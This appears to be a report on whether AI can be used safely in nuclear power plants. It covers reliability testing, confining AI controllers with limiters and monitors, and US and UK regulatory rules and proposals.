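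In August 2006, too much traffic on an internal network at Browns Ferry Unit 3 made the controllers of two recirculation pumps stop responding. These pumps help control a boiling-water reactor by driving water through its core. Losing both left too little flow for the reactor's power level, which can cause the power to start swinging. The operators followed their procedures and shut the reactor down by hand.

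Equipment that cleaned the plant's water failed at the same time. NRC (2007) notes that its controller was on the same network and had a built-in duplicate. The duplicate did not help, presumably because the same traffic reached both. Staff could not determine whether this controller had caused the excess traffic or had also been disrupted by it. They disconnected the pump controllers from the network before restarting, and later installed firewalls to limit the traffic that could reach them.

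The NRC's chairman told Congress in a letter that the reactor had been at 40% power and that all safety systems had worked as designed (NRC, 2007). The agency was confident that there had been no cyberattack because the control network had no outside connection, but it never conclusively identified the source of the traffic.

The fault at Browns Ferry disabled several devices at once and added to the demands on the safety systems, but it did not disable the safety systems themselves. An AI program that sent too many requests over a shared network could cause a similar failure even if all its answers were correct. How far the failure would spread depends on what else is on that network, and a protection system with its own wiring would still work.

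### Can small mistakes cascade?

The nuclear safety expert Sofia Guerra told 404 Media that she worried about "small mistakes made by AI systems that cascade". Small failures are already common in nuclear plants, but separate layers of protection stop nearly all of them from cascading. Sensors fail, pumps stop and controllers freeze, usually with no worse result than an unplanned shutdown.

The reply is strong for a mistake in running the plant but weaker for one that engineers build into several layers before the plant starts. In a report for the AI Now Institute, Guerra and Khlaaf apply this argument to language models that draft licensing documents. They argue that licensing exists so that the people responsible for a plant understand and control its risks, and that the documents are only a means to that end. They say a minute mistake in the process could have catastrophic and cascading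 consequences.

Suppose a language model overstates how much water a pump delivers during a certain accident, and nobody notices. Engineers could then set the shutdown limit too high, choose too small a backup pump and write a procedure that gives operators too much time. All three safeguards would work as designed, but they would be wrong because they relied on the same incorrect flow figure. Tests before start-up would probably reveal an error in the pump's ordinary flow, but they are less likely to reveal one that concerns conditions engineers cannot safely create in a real plant.

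At Fukushima, early decisions weakened several defences at once. Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, point out that the height of the sea wall and the position of the emergency generators were decided before construction began. Both contributed to the severity of the 2011 accident. The plant had more than one generator, but a single flood could reach most of them. Verma and Williams argue that decisions about AI today could likewise contribute to accidents years later, and that AI could leave operators and regulators with fewer skills to prevent them.

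Whether a mistake could cascade into a severe accident depends on how many layers of protection it affects, rather than how small it is. A wrong instruction to one valve affects one layer, while a wrong assumption in the safety analysis may affect all of them. Guerra and Khlaaf show that the second kind of error is possible, but they do not say how often it occurs, and careful reviewers will catch some errors whether a person or a machine made them. Guerra views nuclear power positively. "It's safe because we make it safe", she says in AI Now Institute's *Power Companies Are Using AI to Build Nuclear Power Plants*. She worries that companies in a hurry will weaken the work that keeps the layers reliable and separate.

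### Passive cooling and remote microreactors

Passive safety systems rely on physical effects such as gravity and the rise of warm water instead of powered pumps. Westinghouse, for example, designed its AP1000 reactor to cool the core for 72 hours after an accident without operator action or outside power. In many reactors the chain reaction also slows by itself as the fuel heats up. A false sensor reading cannot change these effects, so they protect against an AI system's errors better than another layer of software would.

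Mascherona and colleagues call passive systems highly preferable but not sufficient for every accident scenario, which is why small modular reactors also have systems that need electricity or human action. Some passive systems depend on a valve opening at the right moment. An AI controller with authority over that valve could keep it closed, and poor maintenance could leave it stuck. The forces that drive natural circulation are also weaker than a pump's, so a partly blocked pipe or trapped gas has a greater effect. Engineers also have to calculate how well the cooling will work, and they may use AI to do so.

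Passive cooling helps most if the AI cannot disable it. Suppose that, in the event tree, passive cooling prevents fuel damage in 99 of every 100 cases in which both protection and recovery fail. With shared data, the chance of fuel damage would then fall from one in 10,000 per year to one in a million. If the AI could also disable passive cooling whenever it defeated the other systems, the chance would stay at one in 10,000.

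Very small reactors reduce the possible damage as well as its probability. A microreactor that produces 5 megawatts of electricity makes about 15 megawatts of heat. A day after shutdown, its decay heat is roughly 75 kilowatts, compared with about 15 megawatts for a large reactor. In a suitable design, 75 kilowatts may be little enough to pass through the reactor's walls into the surrounding air or ground. The core also contains much less radioactive material that could escape.

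A remote site has fewer people living nearby, but help takes longer to arrive. If the AI controller and the distant operators depend on the same data link, one false picture can mislead them both, and the recovery rate of nine in ten would then be optimistic. A microreactor that cools itself for weeks could tolerate this because a crew would have time to travel there, but one that needed a pump within an hour could not.

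Core damage frequency alone is a poor way to compare such different reactors. The NRC developed its core damage frequency goal for water-cooled plants, and some new designs have no solid fuel that could melt. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) describes the agency's proposal for a broader risk measure that would suit any type of reactor.

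The chance of an accident also rises with the number of reactors. Matching the output of one large 1,000-megawatt plant would take 200 microreactors of 5 megawatts each. If each microreactor had a core damage frequency of one in 10,000 per year, the fleet would have an accident about once in 50 years on average, though each accident would release far less radioactive material than one at a large reactor could. Burnell, an NRC spokesman, told Fierce Network's *AI + Nuclear* that a US plant of any size must be able to shut down safely under adverse conditions and protect the public if an accident occurs. If all 200 microreactors ran the same AI model, many sites might have to meet that requirement on the same day because of a single error.

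## Can an AI component be shown to be reliable enough for a reactor?

The event tree used an invented figure for how often an AI controller upsets the plant, but a real risk assessment would need a measured one. In 2024, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that no method existed to quantify the probability that an AI component within a system would fail, and that this made it difficult to trust such a component to perform a function "with any level of integrity".

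The UK regulator, ONR, reported in *Regulatory sandboxing* (April 2026) that research has still not found a suitable way to assure the safety and security of AI where a failure would have significant consequences. But ONR now sees signs that careful design of the whole system may make it possible to demonstrate adequate safety in some applications. The researchers it commissioned consider AI technology immature, so they expect progress to depend heavily on the wider nuclear and AI industries, according to ONR's *Artificial intelligence (AI)*.

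So the 2024 statement still holds for the uses that matter most to safety, but it is too sweeping if taken literally. If a model has one narrow task and does not change, engineers can test it and put an upper limit on its failure probability, much as they would for a valve. Getting that limit low enough for a reactor is difficult.

### How many tests?

Suppose a model fails with probability p each time it runs. The chance that it passes n independent tests without a single failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1% and n is 300, that chance is about 5%. After 300 tests with no failures, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 1%. The same reasoning gives a rule of thumb for any large number of flawless tests:

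upper limit on the failure probability ≈ 3/n

The last column of the table shows how long it would take to collect the tests from real events if each of the 94 US reactors had one suitable event a year.

| Failure probability to show | Flawless tests needed | Time to collect them from real events |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10 | 30 | 4 months |
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 years |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 320 years |
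| Below 1 in a million | 3 million | 32,000 years |

These are minimum figures. If the model fails once during the tests, showing a failure probability below one in 10,000 takes about 47,000 tests instead of 30,000. If its developers retrain the model to correct the fault, they have a new model and must start the tests again.

Real events are too rare, so most tests would have to use simulators. If each simulated accident takes an hour, 100 computers could run 30,000 of them in less than two weeks, and three million in about three and a half years. That is expensive but possible, so with enough computing power, the number of tests is not the worst problem.

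Bye contrasts AI that is right 94% of the time with the one-in-a-million failure rates that nuclear process control needs. By the same calculation, about 50 flawless tests would be enough to show 94% accuracy, while the nuclear figure would require three million. The two figures measure slightly different things, since many wrong answers would do no harm. But a 6% error rate is 60,000 times one in a million, and harmless errors are unlikely to account for a gap that large.

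Some nuclear tasks have much lower reliability targets. ONR describes a "sandbox", an exercise in which regulators and companies examine a possible use of a new technology before anyone asks for approval. In this one, Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building the Hinkley Point C plant proposed using AI on X-ray images of welds. One model would separate images with defects from clear ones, and another would decide which defects needed action. A qualified person would review all the actionable defects but only a sample of the rest.

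The target, already the industry's standard, is to detect 90% of actionable defects with 95% confidence. By the rule of thumb, the system could meet it by finding all of about 30 test defects. Such a small test is reasonable because inspection is only one of several defences against a leak.

Even so, 30 good examples may be hard to find, because manufacturers of nuclear parts produce few defective welds. According to ONR, the developers also train and test their models only on images of defective welds. These tests can show how many defects the system misses, but not how often it would raise a false alarm on a sound weld.

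### Representative of what?

The rule of thumb works only if the tests cover the same conditions as real use, in the same proportions. Nobody knows exactly what those conditions and proportions are for a reactor accident.

Suppose the simulator cannot reproduce 1% of real disturbances, and the model fails in one in ten of those. Those cases alone would make it fail in one in 1,000 real disturbances. Yet the model could pass 30,000 simulated tests, and its developers would conclude that its failure probability was below one in 10,000. Another million tests on the same simulator would increase their confidence without revealing the error.

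Tests also have to be independent. A recording of 30,000 seconds of steady operation is closer to one test than to 30,000. The Purdue researchers had recordings of 24 emergency shutdowns at PUR-1. Even if a detector handled 24 new shutdowns perfectly, its failure probability could still be as high as 12%.

A representative test cannot show how reliable a model will be under deliberate attack, because an attacker looks for the inputs on which the model fails. A model that fails on one random input in a million could fail every time when an attacker chooses the inputs.

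Conventional software faces the same arithmetic, but engineers do not rely on testing alone to assess it. They write down exactly what the program must do, and then inspect the code or sometimes prove mathematically that it does so. This works for a program that has to raise an alarm when the pressure exceeds a set value. It does not work for a model that has to recognise an unhealthy pump from its vibrations, because nobody can write a complete description of an unhealthy pump. (If someone could, there would be little need for machine learning.)

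Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), part of the research behind ONR's statement, identifies this lack of a specification and the opacity of AI models as basic obstacles. The lack of a specification limits what tests can achieve, because testers need to know the right answer, and makes it hard to list in advance what could go wrong. The three regulators go further and argue that, for most AI systems, testing alone cannot provide any significant assurance of safety.

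Test results from one location also do not reliably apply to another. The regulators give the example of a model that monitors an auxiliary building for fire. If a plant wanted to use it in a room with safety equipment, engineers would have to test it again, even though the task looks the same, because the lighting, equipment and sources of smoke may differ from those in the original building.

### Confining the AI

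If nobody can show that an AI component is reliable enough by itself, the main alternative is to make the plant's safety depend on something else. Bye cites R. Winther, who asks whether AI can be used safely even if the AI itself is not safe. Their answer is a cautious yes, provided engineers practise confinement, which means restricting the component's inputs, outputs and authority so that they can test it and bound its errors.

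Demonstrating enough reliability is much easier when a conventional safety system backs up the AI. Suppose an AI controller gives a dangerous command once in 100 uses, and the safety system fails to correct one in 10,000 of those commands. If the two failures are independent, a dangerous command gets through once in a million uses. Showing that the AI meets its figure takes about 300 tests without a failure, and engineers already have methods for assessing conventional safety systems. As the event-tree example showed, the benefit largely disappears if both systems rely on the same false data.

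In a stricter approach, designers assume that the AI will at some point send the worst command it can, and show that the plant would still be safe. They then do not need a failure probability for the AI, and its accuracy matters mainly because it affects how often the safety system has to act.

Designers can start by limiting what the AI can do. For example, an AI controller's requests to change the reactor's power could pass through a simple conventional device that blocks any change above 1% of full power. Engineers can analyse that device completely, unlike the AI model. But 30 consecutive increases of 1% would add up to 30% of full power, so the device must also limit the total. Some commands are safe only in certain conditions. Adding water helps when the water level is low but causes trouble when it is high, so the device needs its own measurement of the level.

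The three regulators recommend such limits on a model's inputs as well. If a model was tested on coolant temperatures between 280 and 320 °C, a conventional check can switch it off when the temperature leaves that range. They also favour dividing a large system into small modules with well-defined tasks, so that staff can trace an error to one module and isolate it.

The model also has to stay the same. If it keeps learning in service, its developers would have to show that every way its behaviour could change is safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases. Freezing the model keeps its test results valid for that model, but the plant around it still changes as equipment ages and staff replace parts. ONR wants plants to have a method for deciding how much testing to repeat after a change, and does not think every change requires a complete new set of tests. A replacement sensor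 of the same type might need a brief check, while a new type of fuel might need nearly all the tests again. A supplier can also change a frozen model through a remote update without the plant's engineers noticing, so the engineers need control over updates.

The next safeguard is a monitor that can override the AI. It should be much simpler than the AI and use its own sensors. For example, it could compare a temperature with a fixed limit and hand control to a conventional controller if the temperature is too high. At PUR-1, the reactor's existing safety systems could override the learned model in this way. A tight limit would interrupt the AI so often that the plant would gain little from it, while a loose one might leave too little time to recover.

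If the monitor is itself a learned model, someone has to show that it is reliable too, which is the same problem again. Even a conventional monitor may be less independent of the controller than it looks. Adelard expects commercial software to increasingly contain code written by language models. If the same language model wrote code for both the controller and its monitor, it might have made the same mistake in both.

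The last resort is manual control. The three regulators want designers to settle how operators would know that they need to step in, how they would take over, and when the AI could resume control. They also warn that people who rarely see an AI system fail may stop watching it and so cease to be an effective backup. If a disturbance reaches a safety limit in two minutes and the crew needs ten to understand it, manual control can't protect against that disturbance, however well trained the crew is. It would be better for the AI to hand over to a conventional automatic controller first, and for operators to take over when they are ready.

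### Where confinement works

Confinement suits tasks, such as controlling the level in a tank, that have a numerical output, known physical limits and a separate system that can correct mistakes. It also suits tasks in which failure does little harm. The three regulators mention robots that handle radioactive material inside a sealed glove box, where the small risk of damaging the box may matter much less than the radiation dose that workers avoid.

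A second proposal in the UK sandbox shows that designers also need to check which errors a safeguard catches. Sellafield Limited and Nuclear Restoration Services, which clean up old nuclear sites, are considering AI that uses camera images to identify particular items in mixed waste. It currently detects about 80% of them. The manual process sends no waste to the wrong place, and the companies want to match that while working faster. A gamma-ray detector that uses no AI measures the radioactivity of each item the AI has identified.

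As ONR describes the design, the detector could reveal that the AI picked out the wrong item, but it would reveal a missed item only if it also checked the remaining waste. The missing 20% therefore needs a different safeguard.

Confinement is harder to apply to AI in a protection system, because there may be no further system to correct the AI's errors. The exception is when a conventional protection system works alongside the AI and the safety claim rests on the conventional system. Confinement also works poorly for AI that helps with design or maintenance, because no monitor detects a wrong assumption in a calculation. In that work, safety depends on people checking the AI's output before they use it.

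### Advice is harder to confine

Restricting an AI adviser's access to equipment does not limit the harm its advice can do, because operators can act on that advice. A limiter can block a command to raise power by 20%, but it cannot block the sentence "the leak is probably in the steam generator", which may be right or wrong depending on the state of the plant.

Operators have a better basis for trusting their ordinary instruments than for trusting an AI model. The three regulators point out that operators can memorise the logic of the plant's circuits and usually notice when one malfunctions, for instance by comparing two channels. An AI model gives them little information about how it produced an answer. Bye asks whether there can be human oversight without human insight and leaves the question open, but a crew that cannot tell good advice from bad can provide little oversight.

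For an AI adviser in a control room, the three regulators suggest that a plant identify the existing standards on control rooms, software and safety classification, then look for gaps that AI creates. The plant could fill those gaps with conventional systems or with techniques for studying how the AI fails. This is a sensible way to organise the work, but it does not include a way to fill the largest gap, which is how the crew responds when the advice is wrong.

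Only tests with crews can measure how often wrong advice misleads them. By the rule of thumb, showing that it misleads fewer than one crew in 100 would take about 300 trials in which no crew was misled. With only eight crews, as in each condition of the earlier simulator experiment on automation, the true rate could still be as high as 31% even if no crew was misled.

Designers can still partly limit what an AI adviser can tell the crew by letting it choose only from a fixed set of checks and showing the current readings beside each one. At worst, it would then suggest an irrelevant check or omit a needed one, although a crew could take the absence of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong.

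### A trial run with regulators

The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) has tried to work out what evidence a plant would need for one of the less risky uses of AI. Its International Regulatory Laboratory (RegLab) project brings together regulators, plant operators and technologists. About 30 people from seven countries met in Toronto in October 2025, according to NEA's *AI in nuclear operations*.

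The participants considered a hypothetical AI system that monitors live data from many sensors and looks for behaviour that departs from what operators expect. Its aims were to detect faults early, follow changes in the plant's risk, plan maintenance according to risk, and justify running the plant closer to its operating limits. The participants also drew up a mock case for the system's safety, security and environmental protection, and for safeguards, the checks that keep nuclear material out of weapons. They examined this use of AI and the mock case over two workshops.

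Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) summarises the report that followed in April. Participants saw real potential for earlier detection and lower costs. On the data, they wanted independent verification, records an auditor could trace, and tight boundaries to keep the AI from operating outside its training conditions. The data also had to be representative and well managed as well as plentiful.

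Participants also wanted the AI to "show its working" by giving reasons that people could quantify and audit. But NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* stresses their conclusion that explanations alone are not enough where the safety implications are high. They are right, because an explanation covers one answer and doesn't show how often the AI is wrong. For high-stakes decisions, they suggested corroborating the AI's output with fixed rules or a physics model, or using the AI only to supplement a conventional analysis.

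Running closer to the limits was the most demanding of the four aims. Plants keep a margin between normal operation and their limits, partly because measurements are uncertain. For example, a plant with a limit of 100 units and an uncertainty of 4 might run at 95. If an AI system reduces the estimated uncertainty to 1, the plant might run at 98 and produce more electricity. But if the uncertainty is actually still 4, the true value could be 102.

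A monitoring system that only gives extra warnings leaves the plant's existing margin in place when it fails. But once the plant has used the AI's estimate to justify a smaller margin, its safety case depends on the AI, even if the AI controls nothing. The same failure can then take the plant over the limit.

Participants did not rule this out, but they insisted on diverse and redundant barriers. Their position is sound, although it makes using AI less attractive. If a conventional physics model has to confirm that 98 is safe, the AI adds little to the justification. If the physics model can only show that 95 is safe, the plant depends on the AI for the difference.

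They also suggested that the industry's long experience of human decision-making could help set expectations for AI. This would give a realistic standard, since human operators also fall short of being right 999,999 times in a million. But the comparison is limited because copies of one model would make the same mistake at every plant, while different crews tend to make different mistakes.

RegLab's findings show what a group of informed people would find persuasive, not how well any AI system performs. The Canadian, British and American regulators support the project, but their support does not commit them to approving an AI system. Participants considered technical justification an unsolved problem and recommended working groups on verification, practical boundaries for AI and managing the remaining risk. The NEA planned three more rounds for 2026 and 2027, with topics that include the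 use of AI in preparing safety cases and in cybersecurity (NEA, 2025).

### International guidance and learning in service

In guidance published in September 2025, the IAEA said it expects the accessibility, quantity and quality of data to influence the deployment of AI in nuclear power, along with the industry's safety culture, the business case and the readiness of regulators. Poor or insufficient data would weaken a model's testing as well as its training.

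The guidance reflects the opinions of experts, not a consensus of the agency's member states. It is mainly meant to help countries move AI from research into use, and the IAEA's existing safety standards still apply. According to ONR, a follow-up on safety and security was in preparation in April 2026. In 2024, the three regulators thought it unlikely that the nuclear industry would agree on its own AI standards soon.

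ONR sees early operation as a way to gather evidence. A plant would begin with strict controls on an AI system and relax some if experience showed they were unnecessary. This could work well for frequent tasks. A system that sorts 1,000 pieces of waste a day would supply 30,000 tests in a month, if staff checked every result. But a reactor with one serious disturbance a year would supply only ten tests in ten years, and even if the AI handled all ten correctly, its failure probability could still be as high as 26%.

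## What do existing laws and rules allow?

A plant can gather evidence from early operation only if it can legally install the AI system. No US nuclear regulation deals specifically with AI. The regulations cover people, equipment and changes to the plant, and how they apply to an AI system depends on what the system is used for.

A utility with one large reactor might want an AI adviser in the control room that reads live data and suggests what has gone wrong. Later, it might also want AI to move the control rods.

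### Who may manipulate the controls?

Nearly all existing US reactors are licensed under Part 50 of the federal regulations, published online in the eCFR. Part 50 forbids plants from letting anyone except licensed operators and supervised trainees manipulate the controls. Elsewhere, the eCFR defines an operator as a licensed individual and "controls" as equipment that directly affects the reactor's power or its reactivity, the tendency of the chain reaction to grow or die away.

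The adviser complies with this rule because people still operate the controls. It is less clear whether the rule allows AI to control the rods. A literal reading would forbid it, because a model is not an individual and cannot hold a licence. The same reading would also forbid the conventional automatic rod control that many plants have had for decades. The NRC evidently treats such equipment as part of the plant, not as an unlicensed operator, and the utility could argue that a learned controller is no different. PUR-1 holds an NRC licence, and a learned model moved one of its rods in July 2026, which suggests that the rules do not forbid AI control entirely.

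The utility would still need the legal minimum crew if AI controlled the plant. With one reactor running, each shift needs at least two senior operators and two operators. A senior operator must be in the control room at all times, and a licensed operator must be at the controls.

Part 50 does not currently allow load following, according to *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), a guide to the new rules by the law firm K&L Gates. In load following, a plant automatically changes its output in response to outside signals, such as those from the electricity grid. The utility might therefore get permission for AI that holds the power at a level the crew has chosen, but not for AI that changes the power in response to grid signals.

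### When does a change need approval?

A utility can make some changes to a plant without advance review by the NRC. Under section 50.59 of the regulations, the utility compares a proposed change with its final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the accidents it can withstand. If the change meets any of the eight criteria in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the utility must get a licence amendment first. One criterion is a more than minimal increase in the frequency of an accident, and another is a more than minimal increase in the likelihood that important safety equipment will malfunction. A change also needs an amendment if it could cause a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a result that the report did not consider.

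The utility makes this judgement itself. It keeps a written evaluation and sends the NRC a brief summary at least every two years.

The adviser could go into service this way without prior approval. The utility would argue that the adviser does not affect how any equipment performs its function. But the safety report also covers assumed operator actions and response times. It might assume, for example, that a crew isolates a broken steam generator tube within 30 minutes, which may no longer hold if the adviser sometimes sends crews to the wrong procedure. A careful utility would test this with crews before deciding that it needed no approval, but a less careful one might just classify the adviser as a display. The NRC might not learn of that decision for two years unless one of its inspectors at the plant noticed the new screen.

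The rod controller would almost certainly need an amendment, because it could make rod-movement accidents more frequent or cause a combination of faults that the safety report doesn't cover. NRC staff wrote in a 2019 discussion draft that the criterion about new results is especially important for digital changes because of the risk of common-cause failure. When a change needs an amendment, the NRC reviews it before the plant makes it, and affected members of the public can request a hearing.

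The NRC proposed to loosen this rule in July 2026. The rule currently sets no number for "more than minimal", and the proposal would let utilities use estimates such as core damage frequency to show that a change is small enough. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC sees these estimates as a supplement to existing safety analysis, not a replacement. This approach could work well for a new pump of a type with a long failure record, but it suits AI badly because engineers have no accepted way to estimate how often most AI components fail. A utility could therefore get a reassuring result by entering an optimistic figure.

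The proposal would also make it easier to change safety calculations. A utility now generally needs NRC approval to replace a calculation method in its safety report, unless the NRC has already approved the new method for that purpose. Under the proposal, some replacements would need no prior approval if the utility used an NRC-approved programme to check its models. The NRC would then review the checking process instead of each model. A machine-learning model that fails outside its training data could go undetected if the programme were not demanding enough.

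Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) gives 31 August as the deadline for comments. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told POWER that he wanted the commission to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

### Separation and cybersecurity

The general design criteria, in an appendix to Part 50, require engineers to separate protection systems from control systems. If a control component or a channel shared by both systems fails, the remaining equipment must still meet all the requirements for a protection system. The criteria also require protection against any single malfunction of the equipment that controls reactivity, including accidental withdrawal of the control rods.

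These requirements suit an AI controller well because they apply whatever the cause of the withdrawal. The protection system has to cope with a bad command from a neural network just as it does with a stuck relay. But the word "single" is ambiguous. If one wrong AI output withdraws rods and also reduces the cooling flow, the utility could call that one malfunction or two, and it would have to analyse both effects together only if they counted as one. The July proposal would let applicants justify departures from the criteria within a licence application, without a separate exemption.

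The main cybersecurity rule, section 73.54, dates from 2009. It requires "high assurance" that a plant's computers and networks are safe from cyberattack if they perform or support functions important to safety, security or emergency response. Plants must also assess changes to these systems before making them. A common defence is a data diode, which lets data leave the most sensitive networks but not enter them.

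The adviser could run on a supplier's computers outside that barrier if it only received a copy of the plant's data. Its answers would appear on a separate screen, and no signal would enter the protected network. But an attacker who altered the advice could still influence the plant through the operators who followed it. If crews rely on the adviser in emergencies, the utility should treat it as a system that supports a safety function.

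A rod controller and any updates to its model would belong inside the barrier. An arrangement like PUR-1's, where instructions come from computers in Idaho and Virginia, would be very hard to fit into a large plant's usual defences.

The utility may change its cybersecurity plan without approval if the change does not make the plan less effective, but it must report the change within two months. In June 2026 the NRC proposed replacing some detailed requirements in its security rules, including some for cybersecurity, with performance targets based on risk, according to Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026).

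### More freedom for new reactors

New reactors can use Part 53, an optional set of rules that took effect on 29 April 2026. Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* (2026) summarises its aims. Part 53 requires designers to explain how they divide each safety function between people, automation and physical features such as passive cooling, but it does not require them to give people any particular share (eCFR, *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, 2026).

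The plant also proposes its own staffing numbers for the NRC to approve, instead of having to meet a fixed minimum. Operators must be able to shut the reactor down immediately "from their location", but the rule does not require that location to be at the plant. PolicyRisk, a website that summarises regulations, also interprets Part 53 as allowing remote operation.

The rules give the most freedom to "self-reliant-mitigation" plants, whose designers can show that no accident requires human action to keep the public safe. Employees whose jobs may involve manipulating the controls at these plants hold a general licence under the rule, rather than individual NRC licences, provided they complete the plant's approved training. Staff must still monitor the reactors continually.

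To qualify, a plant must show that no credible human error can disable its safety features. That criterion does not mention errors by an AI controller. The plant's risk analysis should cover those errors, but designers could easily give the controller less attention than the people it replaces.

Part 53 also permits load following, in which a plant changes its output to meet demand. A licensed operator, an automated control system or a specially adjusted protection system must be able to refuse a demand that would endanger the plant. eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* does not specify that the automated system must be separate from the one that follows the demand. The same AI could perhaps do both jobs, and one false reading might then affect both the demand and the refusal. The NRC could still object, because Part 53 elsewhere requires independent layers of defence.

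Some rules require human staff and plain instruments. Each crew must have access to an engineer who knows the plant and has a suitable degree or professional licence, for events that training and procedures do not cover. An AI adviser cannot fill that position. In an emergency, only a licensed person (or, at a closed plant, a qualified fuel handler) may approve a departure from the plant's licence. The crew at Three Mile Island could not see whether a relief valve was open or closed. Control rooms must now show this directly, so an AI model's estimate of the valve position would presumably not count.

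If the utility in the example built a new reactor under Part 53, it would still need the NRC's approval for AI rod control, but it could design the plant and its staffing around AI control from the start.

### What the NRC found in its own guidance

In June 2023 the NRC began assessing whether its rules could accommodate AI. Its contractor, the Southwest Research Institute, examined more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to comply with the regulations. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the institute considered whether AI could fall within each guide's scope, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow AI, and whether it would help someone evaluate the AI. The institute then looked for conflicts in the regulations themselves.

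It found potential gaps in 71 guides and sorted them into eight categories. Many of the gaps come from guides that assume a person will do the work, including ordinary manual tasks, radiation safety, and periodic testing and monitoring, which is the largest category. Guides on control room air and radiation assume people are inside, whereas an autonomous plant might only need to protect its equipment. Guides on training do not settle whether operators should practise tasks that AI normally performs, or when AI should hand control back.

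The other gaps were technical. Guidance on special calculations was generally insufficient for judging AI methods, and lists of tests to run before start-up could leave out AI systems. Software guidance was adequate but might need additions.

The regulations themselves contained few conflicts with the use of AI, because most require an action without specifying that a human must perform it. They also generally do not prescribe a calculation method. The exceptions are calculations of emergency core cooling and of metal's resistance to cracking, which must use models based on physics.

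The NRC concluded in October 2024 that its framework was "generally sufficient". That is reasonable if the question is whether the rules can accommodate AI, but it does not show that they are strict enough. For example, a regulation that never mentions people is compatible with AI but does nothing to protect human oversight.

The contractor recommended new guidance on data quality, tests for rare events, fail-safe design, and calculations. It also suggested a pilot programme and a look at other agencies' work. In September 2025 an NRC working group weighed nine ways to proceed. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) lists new regulations and leaving everything as it is among the least preferred. The group favoured several kinds of guidance, from internal notes for staff to a universal guide on AI. Dennis acknowledged that without guidance, applicants and reviewers struggle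 to tell whether an application is complete. He had earlier said the regulations were flexible enough, but that showing how an AI system can be explained was "a little more nuanced", according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI*.

In *Unregulated nuclear AI is here*, an opinion piece for Fierce Network, communications analyst Steve Saunders argues that the NRC contradicts itself by calling its existing rules sufficient while admitting that it has none for AI. But AI that moves control rods would not be unregulated, because it would have to satisfy the rules on changes, separation and cybersecurity. Saunders has a stronger case on AI advisers and maintenance tools, because a utility can decide for itself that these need no approval and has no AI guidance to help it decide.

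### The strategy in late 2026

The NRC published an AI strategic plan in September 2025. A year later it was preparing a new one, due within months, according to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*. Caroline Carusone, who became the agency's chief AI officer in June 2026, spoke at a workshop that September, mostly about helping NRC staff find information and spend less time on administration. When a plant uses AI, she said, the NRC needs to understand what it does, "what evidence it supports and how it could fail".

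Case-by-case judgement needs experienced reviewers, and the NRC has been losing them. In May 2026, Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that the people leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks". The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time posts.

Since an executive order of 29 September 2026, the NRC has been replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" on its website. NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) says both terms refer to the same technologies, so the new name covers ordinary monitoring software and does not imply that any plant has a more powerful kind of AI.

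### National-security limits already in the law

US nuclear law has restricted private companies on national-security grounds since it first allowed them to own reactors in 1954. The table shows the main provisions and how each could affect an AI supplier.

| Provision | What it restricts | How it could affect an AI supplier |
|---|---|---|
| "Inimical" test | Licences that would be "inimical to the common defense and security" | The NRC could refuse or restrict a plant that depends on a supplier it considers a threat |
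| Foreign ownership | Reactor licences for companies under foreign ownership, control or domination | A foreign supplier with enough power over a plant's decisions might count as controlling it |
| Safeguards Information | Access to sensitive details of a plant's security | Staff and computers that handle these details must meet special security rules |
| Export control | Transfers of nuclear technology and assistance to foreign countries or citizens | The supplier may need government permission to employ foreign engineers or sell its product abroad |

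The first two provisions apply to the company that holds the reactor licence, and an entirely American utility can use an AI adviser from a foreign company. The NRC would find it hard to argue that the supplier of an adviser controls the plant. It would have an easier case if the supplier could remotely update a model that moves the control rods. Congress relaxed the foreign-ownership ban in 2024 for owners from many allied countries, so it now targets rivals more narrowly.

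Safeguards Information includes guard deployments and detailed security plans, but not most of what an AI supplier would want. Years of temperature and pressure readings usually don't qualify, even though they could help an attacker build convincing false data. A utility can protect such data by contract, but the Safeguards Information rule does not require it to.

The Energy Department administers the export rules for nuclear technology, known as Part 810. These can apply inside the United States, because explaining controlled technology to a foreign engineer in Ohio may count as an export to that engineer's country. Permission is fairly routine for exports to many allies, but exports to China and Russia need individual review. Public information is exempt, so a search model trained only on published NRC documents should cause few problems. But if a model trained on a vendor's private reactor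 designs can reproduce details of them, sending it abroad might count as exporting those designs, even if no document leaves the country.

The NRC can sometimes act against suppliers directly. Companies that provide parts for safety equipment must report serious defects. Under Part 53, contractors who knowingly supply goods or services to a plant may also face enforcement for deliberate misconduct. Neither rule requires AI suppliers to hold a licence, and a supplier who makes an honest mistake in a maintenance tool would probably fall outside both.

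The NRC's most drastic power is to take control of a plant or recover its nuclear material, which it can do when Congress has declared a war or national emergency. But if the plant depended on a model in a supplier's data centre, the government would still need the supplier's cooperation to run the plant.

### Britain and the European Union

British nuclear law relies less on detailed rules. The operator of a nuclear site must reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable and use a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence, to convince the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) that it has done so. The site licence requires the operator to use suitably qualified people for any work that may affect safety, and to have a process for controlling changes according to how serious their consequences could be. ONR can require the operator to get its agreement before making the most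 important changes.

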